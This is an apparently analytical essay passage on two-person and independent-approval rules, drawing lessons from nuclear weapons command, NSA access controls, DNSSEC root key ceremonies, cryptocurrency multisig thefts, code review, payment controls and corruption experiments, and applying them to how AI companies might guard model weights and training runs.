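People who work on nuclear weapons use the term "always/never rule" for two requirements: a weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. These requirements conflict because any lock that helps prevent an unordered detonation also adds a way for the weapon to fail when the president orders its use.

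The conflict is clearest in the choice of who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If the American officer guarding the weapon had the code, the weapon would be as ready as it was without a lock, but the lock wouldn't restrain that officer. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters would restrain everyone at the base, but a broken communication line could then make the weapon unusable. The engineers couldn't settle this themselves. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote that the laboratories were setting their own objectives and needed to know where in the chain of command the code would be kept.

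From the late 1970s, American officials also worried that a Soviet attack on U.S. leaders would leave the country's weapons intact but unusable. Anderson describes a backup for times of tension, in which certain combinations of officials or field commanders can jointly arm a weapon. This k-of-n approval means the codes no longer depend on a single authority.

Safeguards can become targets. Elliott cites a warning from Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, that a rogue missile crew could send false launch requests designed to invalidate the whole stock of authentication codes. This would temporarily ground the missiles rather than launch them, giving an enemy an opportunity to strike.

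Readiness can also conflict with protection against accidents. One version of the B61 bomb had a lock against unauthorized use and two separate safety features against accidental detonation. One of these features required a special signal that the ageing F-4 aircraft couldn't send in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal at the same time as the unlock code, as late as practical. The Air Force instead bypassed the feature when it loaded the bomb, so in peacetime the aircraft stood on alert with the lock and only one of the two safety features working.

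### Keeping the code away from the site

A two-person rule depends on at least one person at the site refusing to take part. It would not stop the revolt that Holifield feared, in which one colonel's order would sway everyone at once, however many guards there were.

NATO partly addresses this by sending orders through separate chains of command. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), NATO commanders authorize the allied unit that will deliver a weapon, and American commanders separately authorize the American unit that guards it. The guards hand over the weapon only after valid orders arrive through both chains. A colonel who controls the allied unit still needs the American guards to cooperate, though he could take the weapon by overpowering them.

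A coded lock can still stop the colonel, because the code can be kept away from both units. Even if everyone at the base agreed to use the weapon, or the colonel forced them to help, they would have to deceive or recruit whoever held the code, or defeat the lock itself. This protection ends once headquarters sends the code to the base, and it never restrains a person with the authority to order the code's release, which in the United States means the president. An AI company could apply the same principle by keeping part of a decryption key away from the team that runs a model, so that the team couldn't unlock a stored copy of the weights even if all its members agreed.

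## What the nuclear record shows, including control of the person at the top

As far as the public knows, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization. A detonation would be very hard to hide, so this part of the record is probably complete. It supports the modest conclusion that the safeguards together have been sufficient for the accidents, mistakes and unstable people encountered so far.

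The nuclear record is weak evidence that these safeguards would stop a determined insider, because the public knows of few attempts. Suppose insiders had made five serious attempts and all had failed. Even if each attempt had a 45% chance of success, that would happen about 5% of the time, so five failures could hardly rule out safeguards that fail almost half the time. After 100 failures, the same reasoning would rule out failure rates much above 3%. It's also hard to tell from the record which safeguard prevented misuse. Anyone trying to misuse a bomb may face screening, guards, a second person and a coded lock, and any one of these might have been enough.

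Secrecy can also hide near misses. Blair (2015) cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list became public only through a freedom of information request. The incidents ranged from mechanical faults to violations of safety rules, including intentional ones. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan noted in their 2014 guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that nuclear operators routinely shared reports of safety accidents but had no comparable practice for security incidents.

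A clean record should reassure an AI company even less. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company might never learn of the theft.

### The Minuteman code

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had personally made sure the Minuteman missiles had coded locks. In January 2004, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

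According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to eight zeros. Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialed in a digit other than zero. Blair thought his commanders worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock delaying a launch the president had ordered.

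The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The military answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair responded with documents. A June 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the eight dials on the launch panel at zero "under normal conditions". That alone doesn't settle the dispute, because crews might have changed the dials before a launch. But the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. An officer turned a switch that sent the dial setting to the missiles. The March 1978 manual did include a step for entering a code. According to the Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, the command made the change to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from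 the centre.

This history is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It doesn't confirm the exact digits, but they hardly matter, since a lock can't restrain a crew that already has the code. The safeguard that failed was control of the code by someone outside the crew. Launching still took two officers, but the lock would not have stopped two who agreed to misuse the missiles.

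Blair also writes that crews napped on duty in violation of the two-person rule and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. The command then decided to employ fewer crews to save money. Each crew would have to work more often, so the command wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, and it removed the code to compensate. The missiles therefore didn't get the kind of lock McNamara had assumed they already had until the Air Force relaxed another safeguard.

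McNamara ordered the locks, but the people whose work they could slow down chose how to set them. A company's directors could be just as mistaken about an approval rule as he was about the locks, unless someone outside the team checks how the rule works in practice.

### Six warheads at Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried 12 cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. None of the missiles should have had a nuclear warhead, but six did. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that over 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads were missing.

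The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces how this happened. Staff at Minot had changed which missiles would go but hadn't updated the documents that crews used for daily work. The crew that opened the storage building failed to check the missiles properly. Three other groups should then have verified what each missile carried, but none did: the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the bomber's own crew. A crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

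The checks weren't independent, because everyone apparently believed the missiles were harmless. Four independent checks that each missed an error 10% of the time would all miss it only once in 10,000 times. Some crews told the board that they didn't think "verify" required them to look at the payload. Shortcuts had also become normal. Crews hitched up the missiles while the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes, was still under way. Minot had once marked missiles without warheads with orange cones and several placards, but by then used one sheet of paper. Bomber units no longer signed for weapons by serial number at each handover, though units with land-based missiles still did.

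Minot had plenty of people to act as second checkers, but their checks failed. An Air Force general told the senators that the root causes were poor leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen. The board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work across the Department of Defense. The board's explanation fits the evidence better, because the shortcuts were established practice and inspectors had missed them. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily decertified 90 people.

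Nobody at Minot was trying to steal anything, so the incident tested the checks only against mistakes. But a malicious insider could have exploited the same habits by mislabelling a missile. An AI company would have a similar weakness if its approval rule covered only training runs that the requester had labelled as sensitive.

Certification doesn't guarantee a competent second person either. In 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug use among missile officers found that 34 had cheated on the monthly exams they took to keep their certification. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 officers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*.

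### When the second person takes part

Bunn and Sagan collected cases from several kinds of organization in which insiders defeated security or tried to. Four of them bear directly on two-person rules:

| Case | Safeguard that failed | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Two bodyguards assassinate Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, 1984 | Selection and placement of guards | Present, and part of the plot |
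| An employee steals 1.5 kg of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant, 1992 | Trust in a long-serving employee | The guide mentions no accomplice or witness |
| Insiders try to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian weapons facility, 1998 | Not specified; Russia's security service said it foiled the plot | Several insiders conspired |
| Robbers take £26 million from a bank in Northern Ireland, 2004 | A vault that needed two managers to open it | Present, but acting under threat |

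The two guards who killed Indira Gandhi were Sikhs, and she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists a few months earlier. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. One of the two was a longtime favourite of hers and the other had recently joined the guard. Her protection failed because the guards colluded, but she had also overruled the people responsible for her safety.

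In the bank robbery, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Assigning the two managers at random, shortly before they opened the vault, might have helped, because the robbers would have had to guess whose families to take. Giving the managers different bosses wouldn't have helped, because the threat came from outside the bank.

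These cases can't show how often two-person rules fail, because Bunn and Sagan chose them to illustrate failures. They also cite a database of crimes, about 10% of which were conspiracies. If a two-person rule prevented every crime by a lone insider and had no effect on conspiracies, about a tenth of the crimes in a similar set would remain. The real share would probably be higher, since some lone offenders would look for partners. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey the guide cites rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

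Managers can also undermine the tests meant to reveal such weaknesses. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the security contractor ran mock attacks whose results could affect its pay. For years, its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, and the guards scored "outstanding". If an AI company tests its approvers with fake requests, the people who benefit from a good score shouldn't know when the requests are coming.

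### Nobody holds a veto over the president

The two-person rule binds the officers who carry out a nuclear order, but not the president who gives it. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that nobody else has to consent to the order or can formally veto it. Many people wrongly believe that the secretary of defense must agree.

This arrangement began as a restraint on the military. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the general in charge of the atomic bomb project reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Harry Truman told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In September 1948, the National Security Council put the principle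 in writing in a document called NSC-30. Truman feared that generals would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Reserving the decision for the president addressed that fear but provided no safeguard against a reckless president.

To order a strike today, the president proves their identity to an officer at the Pentagon by reading a code from a card. The Pentagon then sends the order and the unlock codes directly to the crews. In an attack on the United States, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

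In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to become a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

The codes confirm who gave the order, and the two officers in the control centre confirm that it's genuine, but neither check tests whether the decision is sound, so Hering's question remains unanswered. The Air Force had some reason not to have launch officers judge the decision, since they know little about the wider crisis. If each of them could reject an order after judging the president's state of mind, an enemy might also doubt that the United States would retaliate. But nobody better informed has the formal power to veto an order either.

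Officers can refuse an illegal order, and the law prohibits unnecessary or disproportionate attacks. Rudesill, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, doubts that this would reliably stop a president determined to strike. The system has never carried out a real nuclear order, so nobody knows how its informal checks would perform. An officer's refusal also doesn't veto the order, because the president can look for someone else who will obey.

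A president's order for one nuclear strike may also give crews the means to launch others. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a "universal unlock code" that would let crews fire all their missiles. A president who was about to lose contact with the Pentagon might release it along with the order for a limited strike, in case the war escalated. Commanders and crews would then have the codes for launches the president hadn't ordered. Changing the codes often takes a full day at missile bases and longer for submarines, some of which might need weeks to return to port. An AI company would make the equivalent mistake if it approved one experiment by handing over a key that opens every model.

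### Proposals for a second approver

Earlier reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and crew mistakes, as Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations observes, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike by the president. The war in Iran has made the debate more urgent. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had increased the risk of an indefensible nuclear strike.

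The proposals differ mainly in who would have to agree:

- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the secretary of defense and the attorney general should confirm an order and its legality.
- The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first strike is valid and legal, according to Rep. Gabe Vasquez's *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026).
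- An amendment from Sen. Ed Markey (2025) would bar funding for a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike.
- A proposal in Responsible Statecraft (2021) would require two other officials to agree to any nuclear strike, including retaliation.

The president can dismiss the secretary of defense and the attorney general, so neither is an independent approver. Requiring their consent could still matter, because a president who had to fire one of them during a crisis would lose time, and other people would learn that something was wrong. Congress is far more independent, but assembling and persuading it could take days.

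The main practical objection is that a second approver could cause a fatal delay. This objection is serious if missiles are already on their way, but much weaker for a first strike, because the United States would usually choose the timing. Rudesill expects that a decision to use nuclear weapons today would probably have more in common with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which officials had time to discuss, than with a Cold War surprise attack. The proposal in Responsible Statecraft is meant to cover retaliation too, by choosing officials whom the Pentagon could reach as quickly as it could reach the president.

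The First-Strike Security Act makes an exception for launching on warning, when sensors report an incoming attack. Rep. Scott Peters, who supports the bill, concedes that some critics think this weakens it too much, but replies that no law can limit the president's sole authority and still leave the president completely free to respond to a crisis. The exception would avoid delay in a real attack, but it would also let the president launch on a false warning without a second approver.

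The constitutional objection is that the president is commander in chief, so Congress can't make a military order depend on someone else's consent. Rudesill answers that Congress already sets rules for how presidents decide on covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance, and that it can do the same for nuclear weapons. In 1950 Truman's White House said that "by law" only the president could authorize use of the bomb, but no such law existed, and the argument from the commander-in-chief power came later. This history shows that sole authority began as a policy choice, though it doesn't settle what the Constitution allows.

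Rudesill wants a statute because a president can waive rules that a president made. He accepts that even a statute might not stop a determined president, but it would give officials firmer grounds for resisting.

### Authority shared with a committee or an ally

*The President and the Bomb* contrasts the American system with the Soviet one, in which the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, delegated authority to the military. A committee can restrain its leader only if its members dare to disagree. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964, but a vote by the same body under Stalin would have meant very little.

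The United States once shared authority with a more independent partner, one the president could not dismiss. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, so the only use of nuclear weapons in war took place under a rule requiring two governments to agree. An approver independent enough to refuse may still agree because it shares the requester's aims.

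The agreement also didn't last. Although it could refuse a request, Britain was too weak to preserve its right to be asked. By early 1946, the two governments had reduced consent to "prior consultation", and in January 1948 a new arrangement cancelled the original agreement. In 1950, Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed.

### A chief executive's rule for everyone else

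A chief executive who introduces a two-person rule for engineers is in much the same position as Truman. The rule protects the company from disloyal or careless staff, the danger the chief executive sees, but places no new limits on the chief executive. Even a policy that explicitly covers the chief executive has little force if the chief executive can change it alone.

An independent approver can constrain the person at the top only if the rule also protects the approver's role. The Quebec Agreement did not protect that role. A government could protect it by writing the requirement into law.

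Companies have less reason than presidents to object that independent approval would take too long. A president under attack may have only minutes to decide, but copying weights to a new site or starting a large training run can usually wait a day. Some acts can't wait, such as shutting down a model that is attacking other systems. A company can let one person stop a model in an emergency while still requiring independent approval to copy it, retrain it or remove its limits.

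## Case records from intelligence agencies, internet keys, software and finance

Thieves have tested approval rules far more often outside nuclear forces than within them, and several got past them. In some cases the approvers weren't really independent of one another, in others they were independent but misunderstood what they were approving, and in others the organization announced a rule but never fully enforced it. More approvers would have prevented few of these failures.

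### The NSA's rule after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA) adopted its two-person rule because one insider, Edward Snowden, acting alone, copied classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents over some nine months, according to an audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General (2016). He was a system administrator. System administrators keep an organization's computers running and can often read far more than their work requires. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee that the agency had about 1,000 of them (The Washington Times, 2013).

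Alexander conceded that the system had failed and, according to Rappler, promised a "two man rule". Bruce Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a news report of the details Alexander later gave. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. Alexander warned that the rule would take time to spread across the agency, which had some 15,000 sites to fix. He said the server rooms holding such data were already locked and only a team of two could enter them.

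Three years later, the Inspector General examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. The agency had fully implemented two of the seven and partly implemented two others, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry, but auditors who visited four sites found unlocked server racks at three of them. They also found too little oversight of people inside the rooms. Someone with a valid reason to work on one machine could therefore reach others unless the second person was paying attention.

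Locked rooms also don't stop an administrator who works over the network from another building. The NSA had separate measures for that, including stricter login checks and software to monitor administrators. The audit found the login checks incomplete and the monitoring ineffective.

The NSA had also promised to reduce the number of people with special access, but it didn't know how many there were because officials no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. The agency withdrew access from some users, made them reapply, and treated the number who returned as a reduction. The number of people with special access then rose steadily. In June 2015, the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures, although some of those were only partly done.

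The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress under great urgency, and that no set of measures could eliminate insider risk. Both points are reasonable, but the rule for data centres was still not fully in place years later. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021, from the agency's own inspector general, states that two-person access controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms". NSA OIG's next *Semiannual Report to Congress* repeats the finding in the same words, almost nine years after Alexander's announcement. Neither report gives the number of rooms that failed, so the rule may have worked at many sites.

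The rule was also limited in scope because it applied to system administrators. Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA software developer, admitted in a guilty plea that he had taken classified material home from 2010 until March 2015, which included time after the rule came into force.

An AI company could easily repeat the NSA's mistakes. Its board might hear that two-person control of the weights is "complete" when the company has secured one storage system and left copies on others. The people who report progress shouldn't be the only ones who check it, and the first check should count the people with access and list where the copies are.

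### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

Computers use the Domain Name System to look up the numerical address that belongs to a name such as example.org. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts from a single key for the system's root. Someone who stole that key and could intercept network traffic could forge answers that pass the check.

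ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. An affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), operates the key as part of what are called the IANA functions. Every few months, a group meets at one of the sites to use it. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who must take part:

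| Step | People required |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Open the safes | Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs |
| Activate the signing device | Three of seven "crypto officers" |
| Rebuild the key that protects the backups, if necessary | Five of seven holders of key shares |

The first three steps require at least seven people, and nobody may hold more than one role. The crypto officers have physical keys to deposit boxes inside a safe, and the boxes contain the cards that activate the device. An officer who wanted to misuse the root key would need the staff to open the room and the safes, and the staff would need three officers to open the boxes.

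IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers and share holders to come from separate organizations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name, and the seven officers for the eastern site come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. An ICANN executive might be able to order every employee in the room to cooperate, but has no such authority over the officers.

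IANA calculates that the chance of finding a group able to collude is less than one in a million, even if 5% of the people in these roles are dishonest. This assumes that each person's dishonesty is unrelated to everyone else's. That would be hard to defend for seven employees with the same boss, but it is much more plausible when three of the seven work for unconnected organizations on different continents.

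The outsiders also watch the ceremony. George Michaelson, one of the officers, writes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that he checks seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags, and confirms that the staff follow a written script. The officers never handle the root key. ICANN livestreams the event, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes public witnessing as one of a ceremony's two main purposes, along with producing the signatures.

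Watching the ceremony helps only if the witnesses can tell what the device is about to sign. Verisign prepares the signing request a month or two in advance and sends it to IANA. During the ceremony, the administrator computes a short fingerprint of the request file, and a Verisign representative confirms that it matches the fingerprint of the original. If someone had replaced the file on IANA's computer, the fingerprints would differ.

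IANA's policy sets the PIN on every officer's card to 11223344 and publishes it. This does little harm, because the protection comes from the safes, boxes and witnesses, and nobody at IANA thinks the PIN is secret. The Minuteman code of eight zeros was similarly weak, but McNamara believed it was restraining the crews.

The outsiders are not fully independent, because IANA chooses them from volunteers. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can also change the practice statement, and it alone decides whether a change is important enough to announce. An executive who controlled that committee might weaken the rule without recruiting any officers. The main protection is that the officers and anyone watching the livestream would probably notice if the next ceremony needed fewer people.

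Delays are tolerable because the staff produce signatures for a whole quarter in advance. A failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days. The pandemic was more serious because many officers couldn't travel. In April 2020, IANA revised its policy to let staff make signatures further ahead. Several officers sent their deposit box keys to the site and watched remotely while staff opened the boxes. This kept the system running, but for that ceremony the outside officers could no longer block the process by withholding their keys.

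Michaelson's remaining worry is that both sites are in the United States. A government order could keep foreign officers from attending, however many there were.

This design suits a key that people use a few times a year with a month's notice. An AI company could hold a similar ceremony to release the master key for its stored weights, but not for the many small training runs that researchers start every day.

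### Two thefts from wallets that needed several signatures

Owners of large cryptocurrency holdings often use wallets that release funds only when a transaction is signed with several keys. Software enforces this requirement, so an organization can't neglect it as the NSA neglected its server racks. But the software can't verify that the keys belong to separate people, or that those people understood what they signed.

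Ronin, a network built for players of the online game *Axie Infinity*, needed signatures from five of nine "validators" to release funds. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them, and a community organization called the Axie DAO ran another. In November 2021, when traffic was very heavy, the DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked Sky Mavis's permission to sign for the DAO.

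In March 2022, attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems and got its four keys, then used the old permission to get the fifth signature. They took about $620 million. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money.

Compromising one organization was enough, although the threshold of five out of nine seemed to require compromising several. Even without the forgotten permission, the attackers would have needed only one more validator. Sky Mavis announced afterwards that it would require eight signatures, which helps only because the company ran fewer than eight validators. It would have been more direct to count organizations, for example by accepting no more than one signature from each.

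The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was larger and worked differently. On February 21, 2025, several people at Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. Attackers had compromised a developer's computer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that the signers used. The page displayed the expected transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took about $1.5 billion within minutes, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korea.

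The attackers needed neither a dishonest signer nor stolen keys. The signers' separate hardware devices could have revealed the substitution, but they showed the transaction as code that was hard for a person to interpret. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and later said he hadn't fully checked the transaction.

If Bybit had required ten signers and all ten had relied on the same page, the attackers would probably still have succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this danger of shared mechanisms in 1975. The signers needed a second description of the transaction, in plain language, from software that Safe didn't supply. Root key ceremonies include a similar check when Verisign confirms the fingerprint.

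Someone approving an AI training run could be deceived in the same way. The request might describe a safety experiment while the attached configuration file sets up a different run. The approver should see a description generated from the file itself, and the company should run only that file.

### A second reviewer for software changes

Many software companies don't let engineers change important code until a colleague has read the change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that Google applies this rule to nearly all its code. Most changes had just one reviewer. The median change altered only 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours. Small changes make the rule practical and give the reviewer a fair chance of understanding each one.

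Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after a software installation that no second person had checked. In late July, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, where old code then sent millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that no second technician had reviewed the installation and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. A reviewer with a list of the eight servers could have caught the missed one.

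The systems that store code can enforce review automatically. On GitHub, the most widely used of these services, a project can block any change that lacks another person's approval. Whoever runs the project also chooses whether administrators can bypass the block and whether an approval lapses if the author later edits the change. If approvals don't lapse, an engineer can get approval for harmless code and then add unreviewed code.

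Attackers can also bypass code review. SolarWinds made a network management program called Orion, which had about 33,000 customers according to NSA OIG. Attackers got into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished program and inserted their own code during that process. Engineers could have reviewed every line of the company's source code without seeing it. SolarWinds sent the result to thousands of customers as an ordinary update in 2020, and the attack went undetected for months. The equivalent at an AI company would be a training run that differs from the one its approvers reviewed.

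A patient attacker may instead become the second person. XZ Utils is a small compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it almost alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden way into other people's computers. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the release packages, not in the public source files. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the malicious code after noticing that some logins took about half a second too long.

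A rule that both maintainers must approve each release would have relied on Collin, who was overworked and had good reason to trust his colleague. Large AI companies have many more potential reviewers than XZ Utils had, but only two or three people may understand some of their specialized systems.

Successful reviews rarely become widely known, but one did in March 2021. Someone added malicious code to PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and disguised it as spelling corrections by two well-known developers. Other volunteers read the changes and questioned them within hours, before the code was in any release. The public knows about this because PHP is developed in the open, whereas a company that stopped a similar attempt internally might never disclose it.

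### Dual control of payments, and what fraud data can show

In a typical payment system, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. Some banks make the second employee retype the amount from the original document, because a person who only has to click "approve" may not look closely.

Citibank used a three-person rule in August 2020, when it needed to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. One person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a third gave final approval. The software would also pay off the entire loan unless staff filled in three fields to redirect the principal to an internal account. All three people believed that one field was enough, so Citibank sent out nearly $900 million. It took two years of litigation to establish that the lenders had to return the money.

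The final approver looked at the request and had no motive to let it go wrong, but he shared the other two employees' mistaken belief about what the screen meant, so his approval added almost nothing. A plain warning of the total about to leave the bank would have helped more than a fourth approver.

Fraud investigators have the best figures on how often insiders work together. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collected 2,110 cases from 133 countries for *Occupational Fraud 2022*:

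| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 42% | $57,000 |
| Two | 20% | $145,000 |
| Three or more | 38% | $219,000 |

More than half of these frauds involved at least two people, compared with only about 10% of the crimes in the database that Bunn and Sagan cite. The two collections cover different crimes, and fraud often needs a partner, such as a supplier who sends a false invoice. The association also asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated, which probably raised the share of conspiracies. An AI company shouldn't use either percentage as a forecast, but it is hard to treat collusion as a remote possibility given the fraud figures.

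The table doesn't establish that a second person makes fraud worse, because people may recruit accomplices when they are after more money or when a control prevents them from taking it alone. Dual control could raise the share of frauds that involve collusion while reducing fraud overall. Suppose a company would have 60 lone frauds and 40 collusive ones without the rule. If the rule stops 50 of the lone frauds and none of the collusive ones, the total falls from 100 to 50, but the collusive share rises from 40% to 80%.

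The 50 prevented frauds would rarely appear in the data. An employee who gives up a plan because a colleague would have to sign leaves nothing for an examiner to investigate. A colleague who sends back a suspicious payment may record it as an error. Estimating how much fraud the rule prevents would require comparing similar organizations with and without it, or introducing it at some branches before others.

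The association's figures on rank are relevant to the problem of leaders who control the approvers. Owners and executives committed 23% of the frauds, with a median loss of $337,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Examiners blamed about 20% of all cases mainly on someone overriding existing controls. Some of the executives probably didn't need an accomplice, because they could tell a subordinate to release the payment.

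## Laboratory and hospital experiments on second approvers and checkers

Experiments can measure what fraud records leave out, because researchers can have some people decide alone and others in pairs, then compare the results. Economists have done this with games about bribery and lying, which bear on collusion. Medical researchers have done it with drug checks, which bear almost entirely on honest mistakes.

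### Bribing one official or two

Many businesses and governments call the two-person rule the "four-eyes principle". Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. The instructions used neutral wording and never mentioned bribes, but one player was in effect a firm and another an official. Each round had up to three steps:

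1. The firm started with 12 units of money and decided how many to send to the official. The experimenter tripled the amount sent.
2. The official accepted or rejected the money. An official who rejected it kept only a third, and the rest went to the public.
3. An official who accepted could then do the firm a favour. This cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16, and took 24 from the public.

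"The public" meant four other participants or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors without Borders. A unit was worth five euro cents. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who reciprocated a bribe could hope for another.

In some groups, two officials had to agree. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Either official could block the deal by refusing to agree.

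| | One official | Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | Two officials sharing the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe, in units | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Corrupt deals completed | 25% | 47% | 42% |
| Completed after both first voted for the favour | – | 24% | 22% |
| Completed after a split first vote | – | 23% | 20% |

Adding a second official with a veto nearly doubled the rate of corruption. If the two officials had decided independently, and each had behaved like the officials who worked alone, both would have agreed to a bribe only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), or somewhat more because large bribes tempted everyone.

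The increase came from officials who first voted against the favour and then gave in, as the last two rows show. If every first "no" had blocked the deal, the rate would have been 24% or 22%, slightly below the rate for a lone official. When the first vote was split, the official who wanted the deal prevailed 73% of the time if each official received the full bribe, and 53% of the time if they shared it.

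Schikora also sorted the 132 statements that officials made in their messages. More than half were about how to keep receiving bribes, for example by refusing a small bribe so that the firm would send more next time. Only about 12% mentioned the harm to other people. When one did, the other official usually answered with a reason to continue the arrangement, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

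The 25% figure for lone officials counts only completed deals, so the remainder includes officials who took the money and did nothing in return. Officials accepted bribes about as often with a partner as without one, but having a partner affected whether they kept their side of the bargain. Completed deals are still the right measure for an AI company, because the model weights are not moved if a dishonest approver takes a bribe and then refuses the request.

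### Whether the approvers can talk

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with three-person groups in China and Germany. Group members could talk before agreeing on a decision, and the groups were more corrupt than individuals both when paying bribes and when taking them.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a different result when they put the second person on the other side of the deal. Both people had to choose to pay the bribe, and they couldn't communicate. Pairs paid fewer bribes than individuals when the game was repeated, but there was no difference when people played only once.

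These experiments differed in several ways, so *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student project at the University of Passau, varied only communication. In it, 177 people played a game in which a bribe went through only if two officials both accepted it. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
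| Each official's chance of accepting | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
| They gave different answers | 50% | 11% and 10%, depending on who refused |

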